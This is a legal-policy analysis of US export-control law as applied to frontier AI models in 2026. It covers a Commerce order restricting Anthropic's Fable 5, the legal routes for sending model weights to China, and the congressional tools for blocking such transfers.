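Suppose one Canadian uses Fable 5 in Toronto and another uses it in Boston on a work visa. For the Toronto user, Commerce has to show that something controlled left the United States. The model's reply left the country, but the model itself did not. For the Boston user, nothing crossed a border, so Commerce needs the deemed export rule, which applies only when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person.

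BIS has interpreted "release" fairly narrowly. In a 2016 rule, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A person who types a question into Fable 5 sees neither the weights nor the source code and learns little about how the model works. On this reading, Anthropic provided a service to the Canadian in Boston without releasing anything.

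Three BIS advisory opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion. In the first, BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. It also concluded that the provider had no duty to ask about customers' nationality. The 2011 opinion dealt with the provider's staff, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) reported that cloud companies did not need deemed export licenses for their foreign IT administrators.

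The last of the three opinions most resembles the Fable 5 case. A company wanted to let foreign customers, including foreign governments, run encryption software on its American servers without downloading it. BIS replied in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that this did not export the software, so there was no basis for requiring a license. All three opinions were still on BIS's website when the letter went out. A company that had read them would reasonably have concluded that it could offer a model to foreign users without a license.

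BIS's earlier guidance doesn't settle whether access to a model is an export. The 2009 opinion concerned customers who ran their own programs on rented machines, and BIS warned that different facts could lead to a different result. Anthropic supplies a model that composes the answer, which is quite different from renting out a processor. In 2014, BIS also said that "there may be export of technology in this context", even though there was no export of software. BIS did not explain this, but the statement leaves room to argue that an answer from a server can carry controlled information.

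Meanwhile, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January. The bill would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read it as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. The bill is fair evidence that the House believed this, but weaker evidence that BIS lacked the power, because legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

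Gizmodo quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, as saying the letter was so badly drafted that it "might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". Lutnick had required a license to export the models. If chatting with a model does not export it, Anthropic could have left its service running, but an executive who relied on that argument and lost could have faced prison.

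### The government's best answer

Commerce never had to defend the order in court, so the arguments for its legality come mostly from outside lawyers. The best defense is probably that some of the model's answers could contain controlled technical information, and sending that information to a foreign user would be an export under the ordinary rules. If the company cannot reliably stop the model from giving such answers, the only sure way to prevent the export is to block access. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to justify a blanket ban as this kind of preventive measure, so the case depends on how well the safeguards work, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

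The government could also argue that large-scale access to Fable 5 amounts to a slow and incomplete release of the technology. Someone who collects enough of the model's answers can transfer part of its ability to a different model without access to the weights, a process called distillation. Anthropic is badly placed to dismiss this argument because it has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models in this way.

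Harvard Law Review responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the deemed export rule covers source code but not object code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model a release.

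Distillation also takes a very large number of questions. The risk might justify limiting how many answers one customer can collect, or banning customers who are clearly training a competing model, but it gives little reason to restrict someone in Toronto who asks ten questions a day. The same risk exists for every capable model that a company offers online, yet the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models from other companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that this selectivity, together with an existing dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, led some observers to suspect that officials were singling the company out.

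BIS might have had a stronger legal basis in its rules that restrict what Americans may do for certain foreign users, whether or not they export anything. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, a 2021 rule, extended these limits to work connected with foreign military intelligence. Under such a rule, BIS could try to stop Anthropic from serving a Chinese military-intelligence unit without proving that a model's reply is an export, but it could not have used the rule to block access worldwide.

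On balance, the legal case for controlling all foreign access was weak, but the models went offline anyway. There was a better case for controlling particular dangerous answers, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual support to fears about foreign military intelligence.

### No interagency review and no ruling

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review. He said none was required because "is informed" letters do not need formal agreement from the other departments that review license applications (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that another part of the Commerce Department does that work.

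This may well describe normal practice for such letters, and it fits the regulation on military intelligence. But it is a poor answer for section 4817, because the power to send the letter under that section depends on an earlier interagency process to identify the technology. A lawyer defending the order would probably rely on the regulation and say as little as possible about the statute.

At the same hearing, a Democratic member asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if the June review was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In late June, OpenAI had already limited the release of a new model to approved customers at the government's request, apparently without receiving a letter.

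The courts had one chance to rule on the order, in a lawsuit that Legion LegalTech filed against the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, used Fable 5 to build and run its product, and it asked the judge to cancel the order. It claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

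Legion dropped the suit after Commerce lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Anthropic chose to negotiate over the order instead of suing. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore ended without a ruling on whether a reply to a prompt is an export, and the next company to receive such a letter will have no judgment to rely on.

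### What the order means for sharing with China

The legal weaknesses of the June order would be little help to a company that wanted to share a frontier model with China. Most of those weaknesses come from the order's focus on remote access and its worldwide reach, and neither would be at issue if an American laboratory planned to send its weights to a partner in Beijing. Weights are the part of a model that best fits the definition of technology, and sending them abroad is plainly an export. The military-intelligence regulation also names China. BIS would still have to find an unacceptable risk of diversion to Chinese military intelligence, but it could do that without holding a public hearing or asking other departments.

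The government could therefore still stop such a transfer after the list entry for weights was deleted in November 2026. A single official could block it by letter the same day the company announced it. The company could sue, but it would have to withhold the weights in the meantime or risk criminal penalties.

In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick used the same power to remove the license requirement for the organizations named in the annex, on his own written determination that appropriate safeguards were in place. He did this instead of granting them licenses, which would normally have required applications and a review by several departments. The talks beforehand took two weeks, but the exemption itself required only a letter. An official who favored sharing could in principle include a Chinese laboratory in such an annex. That would lift only the requirement imposed by the earlier letter,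 and any other restrictions on the laboratory would still apply.

Lutnick could lift the controls on 30 June and still threaten to reimpose them, because Anthropic held the models. That threat would have little effect if the weights had already been sent to Beijing.

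## What a lawful transfer to China would need in December 2026

As the regulations stood in early December 2026, an American laboratory could probably send closed weights to an ordinary Chinese company without a license. The Commerce Control List no longer names model weights, and not every export to China requires a license. The laboratory would need one if the recipient is on a restricted list, if it knows that the model will serve certain military purposes, or if BIS sends it a letter requiring one.

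It is not entirely clear how the Bureau of Industry and Security would classify model weights now. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, rescinded the Diffusion Rule. The new rule's long summary covers data centers, chips bound for five more countries and chip manufacturing, but mentions no new control on weights.

### Jurisdiction and the control list

Weights on a server in Virginia are subject to the EAR if they count as goods, software or technology. BIS treated them as technology when it wrote ECCN 4E091. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown points out that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before anyone exported AI models. A company could argue that a file of numbers nobody can read is neither a program nor information, but that argument is untested and relying on it would be a large risk.

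It is less clear whether the EAR covers weights trained abroad. BIS kept the Diffusion Rule's claim to jurisdiction over chips made abroad, but Morrison Foerster's list of the surviving parts does not include the matching claim over weights. An American company that trained a model entirely in Norway might therefore argue that the weights never came under the EAR, and BIS might answer that they did because American code and know-how went into them. If the company stored a copy in the United States, that copy would be subject to the EAR.

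Without an entry of their own, weights are normally EAR99 and can go to most Chinese recipients without a license. A specialized model might still fall under another entry, because the list covers technology "required" to develop or produce controlled items, such as advanced chips, certain pathogens and software for breaking into computers. The EAR define "required" narrowly, as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. A general model that can help with chip design among many other tasks probably falls outside that definition, but a model trained on a chipmaker's confidential process data to run that process might well meet it.

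Frontier models blur this line because they can answer so many technical questions. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed in mid-2025 that their advanced models often exceeded human experts in biology. An article in Just Security argues that existing law clearly covers controlled technical information in a model's answers, because the legal definitions depend on what the information is for, not on who or what produced it. That argument is persuasive for an answer that a user can read, but it is much less clear that a model file contains controlled technology merely because someone could run it and get such an answer.

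BIS could also create a new entry quickly. Mayer Brown mentions a holding category, 0Y521, for items that BIS wants to control before it has chosen a permanent classification. In January 2020 BIS used it for AI software that automates the analysis of geospatial imagery, and required a license for every destination except Canada.

### The recipient

Deleting 4E091 made no difference to most Chinese organizations on the Entity List. Supplying a listed organization with any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, typically requires a license. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities* describes a Chinese organization that was subject to this requirement until BIS removed it from the list. BIS added Zhipu, a Chinese developer of large language models, in January 2025. Each entry states how BIS will review license applications, often with a presumption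 of denial.

In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on listed parties to companies they own by half or more. BIS suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027. In December 2026, a laboratory could therefore send weights to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese company without a license, as long as it did not know that the parent would receive them. If the suspension lapses, the laboratory will need a license to send the subsidiary an updated version in mid-January.

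### The end use, and help from Americans

Any item subject to the EAR requires a license for some uses, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and military intelligence, even if the recipient is on no list. Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS emphasized these catch-all controls in a May 2025 policy statement on chips used to train AI models, while it was abandoning the Diffusion Rule.

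For China, the rule on ordinary military use, section 744.21 of the EAR, has required a license only for items in certain control list entries, whereas for Russia it covers everything subject to the EAR. Under that text, a laboratory could send EAR99 weights to a Chinese tank manufacturer that was not on any restricted-party list. BIS proposed in July 2024 to extend the rule to all items. Even under the narrower text, BIS can require a license by letter.

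An exporter can't protect itself by not asking what the recipient plans to do. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from a deliberate effort to avoid the facts. This standard suits a machine part better than a general-purpose model. A Chinese company might use the model only for customer service in December, then win a contract with an intelligence agency in March, when the model is already on its servers. The new use could require a license, but BIS would be unlikely to notice it.

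Section 744.6 restricts what Americans do, whether or not they export anything. Without a license, they may not perform work that they know may assist weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in countries such as China. An American engineer who helped a Chinese military-intelligence unit install freely available weights could break this rule, even though nobody needed permission to download them.

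Running the model may also require a license. The November rule's limits on data centers that serve Chinese companies apply above 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Below that threshold, a Chinese company could rent enough computing power abroad to run several copies of a model like Kimi K3, but nowhere near enough to serve a national market. The rule allows case-by-case review, so a government that approved a transfer of weights could also approve the computing power to use them.

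### Letters from BIS

BIS can override a favorable result on all these tests with an "is informed" letter, as it did to Anthropic in June. Just Security notes that the government does not publish such letters, which often precede a public rule. A laboratory knows whether it has received one, but its investors and Chinese partners may not. BIS may already have told some laboratory not to send its weights to China.

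The Bureau of Industry and Security could easily explain such a letter. In its November rule, it wrote that advanced models could support military and intelligence activities that threaten the United States, with examples ranging from weapons design to cyber-espionage. It was justifying limits on computing power, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a finished model.

### Models built for weapons, and the penalties

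A model built for weapons comes under a different system, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. These rules control weapons, software directly related to them, and "technical data", meaning information needed to design, produce or operate them. A general model doesn't become a munition merely because the Pentagon buys access to it, though a version that a laboratory had adapted to guide missiles would probably count as one.

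American policy is to refuse munitions licenses for China. A law passed after the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square suspended these licenses, though the president can lift the suspension by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest. Advice can count as a "defense service" under ITAR, so American staff could need State Department approval to help a foreign army build a model into a weapon.

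ECRA's criminal penalties are for willful violations, but BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. For a partnership worth $1 billion, the penalty could be $2 billion. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which a laboratory with customers around the world might fear more than a fine.

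### Five possible transfers

Suppose the model is a general-purpose one trained in the United States, it fits no entry on the control list, and BIS has sent no letter about it.

| Transfer | License needed? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to an unlisted Chinese company | Probably not | No list entry applies, unless the laboratory knows of a restricted use or a restricted party behind the company |
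| Weights to a company on the Entity List | Almost always | Most listings cover every item subject to the EAR |
| Weights to a Chinese military institute | Usually | Many such institutes are on the Entity List, and military-intelligence units need a license in any case |
| Access to the weights for a Chinese engineer employed in California | Probably not | A deemed export of EAR99 technology rarely needs a license |
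| Publication for everyone | No | Published weights are not subject to the EAR |

License requirements vary most among military institutes. The National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese armed forces, has been on the Entity List since 2015, so anyone sending it weights would need a license. An unlisted institute that studied battlefield medicine might fall into the gap in section 744.21. If a company tried to use that gap, BIS would have good reason to send it a letter requiring a license.

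For the engineer in California, immigration status matters. Showing the weights to a lawful permanent resident is not a deemed export. A colleague on a work visa can see them because the technology is EAR99, but may still need a license to work with separately controlled technology, such as the design of advanced chips. If the engineer takes the weights to Beijing on a laptop, that is an ordinary export of an EAR99 file, and whether it is allowed depends on who will receive it there. Taking them without the employer's permission could also be theft of trade secrets, even if the export rules allow the transfer.

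The unlisted company looks like the easiest private recipient, but the laboratory would have to investigate its owners, customers and government contracts, and would still have incomplete information. If the laboratory found nothing suspicious, it would have a good defense against an accusation that it knew of a military use, but no ruling from BIS that the transfer was lawful.

### Publication and free speech

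The exclusion for published material in section 734.7 of the EAR covers weights that a laboratory posts on an open website, but not weights it sends to one company under a confidentiality agreement, however responsible the agreement is.

According to the Harvard Law Review, this exclusion reflects the values behind the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Requiring a license to publish is a prior restraint, which American courts view with great suspicion. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged the licensing requirement for encryption source code. A panel of a federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. The courts never settled how far the protection extends.

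Whether model weights count as speech is disputed. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Another Lawfare article replies that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to the strongest constitutional protection. Rozenshtein seems right about the weights file itself, since people don't read it to learn what its creator thinks. But if officials blocked publication because of what the model might tell its users, a court could reasonably see this as a restriction on information.

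Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court has required systems that license speech to provide prompt decisions and quick access to a court. Export licensing doesn't reliably provide either, so it would be a poor fit for weights if courts decided they were speech.

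BIS has already narrowed the publication exclusion once. Since 2020, files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a gun have remained subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. BIS could try to do the same for frontier weights. It could also send the laboratory a letter before a planned release, while the weights were still private and plainly subject to the EAR. Either step would invite a constitutional challenge, and a laboratory that wanted to publish its weights would have a better case than one that wanted to send them privately to a single foreign company.

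Publication would still be a crude way to share with China. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are public. The laboratory would also be giving its product to every competitor.

### Who can say yes

The laboratory can decide for itself whether to make a transfer that needs no license, and BIS can license other transfers after the usual review by other departments. ECRA forbids exporting without a required license, but for most transfers of civilian technology it does not stop officials from issuing one. A presumption of denial is a policy on how to use that discretion, and BIS can change it.

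The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made such a change in January 2026. Its final rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS did this without new legislation. An administration that wanted to share weights could use the same method, or it could approve a single application and leave the general policy alone.

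Among other limits, the statute requires BIS to deny a license if the export would have a significant negative effect on the American defense industrial base. Congress wrote this test with production in mind, so BIS considers whether the military would have fewer American-made items to buy or whether skilled Americans would lose their jobs. Copying a file does neither directly, so an official who favored a transfer could probably satisfy the test.

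A committee from several departments can add a Chinese company to the Entity List by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove it. A license for a specific transfer does not require unanimity, because the company stays on the list and a department that objects can be overruled through the normal appeal process. The president could also settle the matter by instructing the departments, since ECRA gives the president the underlying authority.

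Even with an export license from BIS, a joint laboratory like the one Goldstein and Salib propose would need approval from the Treasury Department. Since January 2025, Treasury's rules on investment abroad have generally barred Americans from entering a joint venture with a Chinese partner to develop an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the old control on weights. Treasury can exempt a venture in the national interest, so the executive branch could approve this step too.

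All this discretion depends on the statutes as they stand, and Congress could take some of it away.

### What a court could do

ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which people challenge federal agencies. If BIS refused a laboratory a license, the laboratory could not ask a judge under that Act to decide whether the refusal was reasonable, but it could argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers.

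Esquel, a Chinese textile group, tried the second argument after BIS put one of its companies on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labor. The federal appeals court in Washington denied it an injunction in 2022, because a company has to show a very plain violation of the statute to win this kind of case. A laboratory that received a letter about sending weights to China would probably have an even harder time, since preventing exports that might help a foreign military is close to ECRA's central purpose.

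The same limits make an approval hard to challenge in court. If BIS licensed a transfer, a competitor who objected would first have to show that it had suffered an injury a court could remedy, and then that BIS had plainly broken the law. A judge is therefore unlikely to force the government to permit a transfer or to block one it has approved.

### Why permission on paper is not enough

A favorable interpretation of export rules can give companies little protection, as data center companies recently learned. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that before November 2026 American rules did not bar data centers from giving Chinese customers remote use of chips that would have needed a license for shipment to China. BIS had supported that reading in its advisory opinions on cloud computing. The November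 rule requires data centers already supplying significant computing power to such customers to obtain a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". For most of them, the deadline is 17 February 2027. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made contestable claims about the legal status of the earlier arrangements.

A laboratory that sent its weights to an unlisted Chinese company in December would be in a somewhat better position, because a new rule could not make a lawful past export a crime. But a partnership would usually also involve corrections, new versions and help from engineers, and BIS could require a license for those at any time. Since nobody can recall weights already sent, the government would also have good reason to act before the first transfer.

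A company can ask BIS in advance for a formal classification or an advisory opinion, but the request would alert the agency that can stop the transfer. Even a license would provide limited security, since BIS can suspend or revoke it without notice. The government also has tools outside export law. Just Security notes that the Department of War (the Pentagon) had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk four months before the June letter.

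An article in War on the Rocks proposes that Congress replace improvised orders with a narrow emergency power over frontier models. Officials would have to make written findings, keep within strict time limits and answer to a court. The proposal covers dangerous models generally, but it would also help a laboratory that wanted to share a model with China, because the laboratory would know what the government had to prove and how long an order could last. Under the present rules, its lawyers can advise that no license requirement applies, but they can't promise that none will apply when the first update is ready to send.

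## How Congress can stop a transfer

Congress has left decisions about technology exports largely to the executive branch, but it can take them back. It can ban an export, review the license, withhold the money officials would need, cancel the rule that allows the transfer, or publicly question the people behind it. Most of these tools work only if the transfer depends on government action. A laboratory that sends uncontrolled weights to an unlisted Chinese company needs no license, federal money or new rule, so Congress could reliably stop it only by passing a new law.

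### A ban in statute

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a broad ban in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled American ones. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban the export of AI technology and intellectual property to China and their import from China. It would also bar American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese organizations. On any natural reading, the export ban covers model weights, and the research ban covers a joint laboratory of the kind Goldstein and Salib propose. If the bill became law, a president who wanted to share would have to ask Congress to change it, whereas today BIS can change its own licensing policy.

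The bill was hard to pass because it was so broad. Its import ban, for example, could have made it illegal for an American to download DeepSeek's free model. Congress has not enacted it, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

A narrower bill, the ENFORCE Act, got further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 3 in May 2024, but it died at the end of that Congress. It would have given BIS clearer authority to require licenses for exporting AI systems that threaten national security, which could include their weights. Even if it had passed, it would have done little to stop a president who favored sharing, because BIS would have decided whether to use the new power.

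The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, has the same limitation. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and it mainly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centers. It could cover remote use of a frontier model if BIS first controlled such models, but it would not cover sending someone the model's weights. The bill was still pending in mid-November, when lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip-export bills, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

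A related House bill from June 2026 would make American cloud companies check whether certain foreign customers are using their data centers to train AI models. Its sponsors are John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House China committee, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips*, 2026). The bill deals with training, so it would not stop an American company from giving away a finished model.

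### Review of individual licenses

Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress before a major arms sale and then wait, usually for 30 days. Congress can block the sale by passing a joint resolution, but a president who proposed the sale will usually veto it, so opponents need two-thirds of both houses. Until 1983, Congress could block a sale without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ended that power in *INS v. Chadha*.

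In 1986 both houses voted to block a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package and vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for about $8 billion in sales, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed resolutions to block some of the sales, but Trump vetoed them and the sales went ahead.

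Congress has more influence over sales than its votes suggest. By custom, the State Department informally tells the senior members of the two foreign affairs committees about a planned sale before it sends the official notice. Any one of them can delay the sale for months by objecting, and the administration often changes the terms to get the objection withdrawn.

The AI Overwatch Act would apply part of this system to chips. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the House bill in December 2025 with six Republican cosponsors, according to *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the Senate version, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), on 30 April.

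The Senate bill sorts data center chips into two groups by performance. BIS would have to refuse every license to send chips in the higher-performance group to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or to companies headquartered there. For chips already on the market, the main threshold is a processing performance of 21,000, about a third higher than that of Nvidia's H100. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the threshold is only 4,800, so a manufacturer couldn't avoid the ban by designing a new chip just under the higher limit.

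BIS could still license the weaker group, but it would have to send the application and the proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days beforehand. The wait would be 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, a period that includes Congress's summer break. BIS would also have to certify, among other things, that the license has enforceable means of ensuring that the buyer does not and will not support the Chinese military, directly or indirectly. The bill would cancel existing licenses and require BIS to refuse applications for new ones within one business day. This requirement would last until two weeks after the Commerce Secretary has sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

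The April Senate text would make BIS wait after the notice but give Congress no special vote. The House version would let Congress block a license through an expedited joint resolution, according to PolicyRisk's bill summary, *AI OVERWATCH Act*. Opponents of a license would get a quick vote, but they would still need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

Neither procedure would apply to weights, because the bill covers chips and products that contain chips. The bill would still disrupt the joint laboratory. Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to have roughly equal computing power, but for each chip license BIS would have to certify that the sale does not harm America's lead over China in installed computing power. An official could not honestly certify that for a sale meant to make the two countries equal.

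### The annual defense bill

A standalone bill needs floor time in both houses and a president willing to sign it. Lawmakers therefore try to attach their bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the military policy law that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A president who dislikes one section has to accept it or veto the whole defense bill. Trump vetoed the NDAA in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

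The previous year's defense law included the FIGHT China Act, which limits American investment in Chinese technology, including AI. These limits make a jointly owned laboratory harder to set up, but they don't cover copying a file to a Chinese company, because that is not an investment. The Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025) reports that the Senate passed the defense law by 77 votes to 20 and that Trump signed it the next day.

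In 2026 sponsors tried to attach three export bills: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The Chip Security Act would make companies track where advanced chips are. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes its aim as detecting and preventing smuggling. The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make advanced chips, including machines sold by foreign suppliers, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*.

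The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. By July, both bills and a third were due to go into a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports the Chinese government's protest that week.

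The three measures then remained pending for months. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate's version had only been through the Armed Services Committee. On 10 November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still described the measures as slated for possible inclusion.

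On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, quoting Politico). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. As of 4 December the three bills were on course to be included in the final defense bill, but neither house had voted on that bill.

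Negotiators had not yet released a final text, so the terms are less certain than the endorsement. By Faisal's account, the AI Overwatch Act would now ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, whereas the ban in the April text had no end date. Congress would get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The bill would also restrict remote use of chips in foreign data centers, a restriction Senator Dave McCormick had sought. The negotiators had also softened the MATCH Act, so that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier draft had banned that work.

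| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it reach model weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's 2025 bill | Not enacted | Yes |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House, not enacted | Only remote use of a model, and only if BIS controlled the model first |
| AI Overwatch Act | Headed for the defense bill, not yet law | No, only chips |
| Chip Security Act | Headed for the defense bill, not yet law | No, only chips |
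| MATCH Act | Headed for the defense bill, not yet law | No, only chipmaking machines |
| Wolf Amendment | In force since 2011, through annual spending laws | Yes, but only for NASA and certain White House offices |

### Bans on spending

Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, used a spending law in 2011 to end most of the agency's dealings with China. The Wolf Amendment bars NASA and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China. Congress has repeated it in later spending laws.

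Later versions of the Wolf Amendment allow an exception if the agency involved certifies in advance that the activity carries no risk of transferring technology with implications for national or economic security. NASA used the exception in 2023 so that researchers it funds could apply to study moon rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back. An agency could hardly certify the same about sharing a frontier model, since the purpose would be to transfer such technology.

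Congress could similarly forbid the Commerce Department to spend money on approving any license to send frontier weights to China. No official could then lawfully work on the application, and exporting without the license would be a crime. But a spending ban would not stop a transfer that needs no license. Congress would first have to restore a license requirement for weights, and in that case it might as well ban the export directly. A spending ban would work better against a joint laboratory that depended on government money.

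A funding ban works less well against diplomacy. In May 2011, weeks after Congress barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China, the office took part in talks with Chinese officials. The Justice Department advised that Congress could not constitutionally restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. The Government Accountability Office disagreed and found that the science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. The science office has a large role in AI policy, so the same dispute could return if a president sent its staff to negotiate a sharing agreement.

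### Disapproval of agency rules

Under the Congressional Review Act, a joint resolution can cancel an agency rule, and senators can't filibuster it. The agency then can't issue a substantially similar rule without a new law. In 2018 Congress used this procedure against a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bulletin on car loans. The bureau had never submitted the bulletin as a rule, but GAO had found that it was one. GAO later found that Commerce's refusal to enforce the Diffusion Rule was also a rule.

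Congress probably can't use the Congressional Review Act to block a single license, because the Act excludes rules that apply only to particular parties. It could use the Act if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its general policy to favor sharing, for example by adopting a presumption of approval for exports of model weights to China. Canceling the new rule would restore the previous policy.

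Congress could try to restore ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights, by disapproving the November 2026 rule that removed it. BIS issued the rule so late in the session that the new Congress could still vote on it in 2027. But a disapproval cancels the whole rule, so lawmakers would also lose its new limits on data centers that serve Chinese companies, a bad trade for anyone worried about China.

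### Hearings, subpoenas and holds

Even when committees can't prohibit a transfer, they can make it unpleasant for those who arrange it. Under ECRA, the chair and the ranking minority member of the relevant committee can each obtain confidential licensing information on request, so an administration can't count on keeping an application secret from the opposition party.

Congressional committees can also question a company's executives. On 3 December 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggled chips for nearly four hours. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), House investigators had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours two days earlier, and at least one senator wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board as well. A laboratory that gave a model to China could expect similar treatment.

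At the end of the hearing, the committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed the motion, which passed by voice vote, CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports. Tillis said Lutnick's earlier reluctance had already led to "two more holds for Commerce positions". A hold is a senator's threat to object to quick approval of a nominee, so one senator can leave a department short of senior staff for some time.

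Subpoenas work better against companies than against officials, because a company can't rely on the president to protect it from prosecution. In 2019 the House held Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross in contempt for withholding documents about the census, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute him.

### Who is hostile, and why

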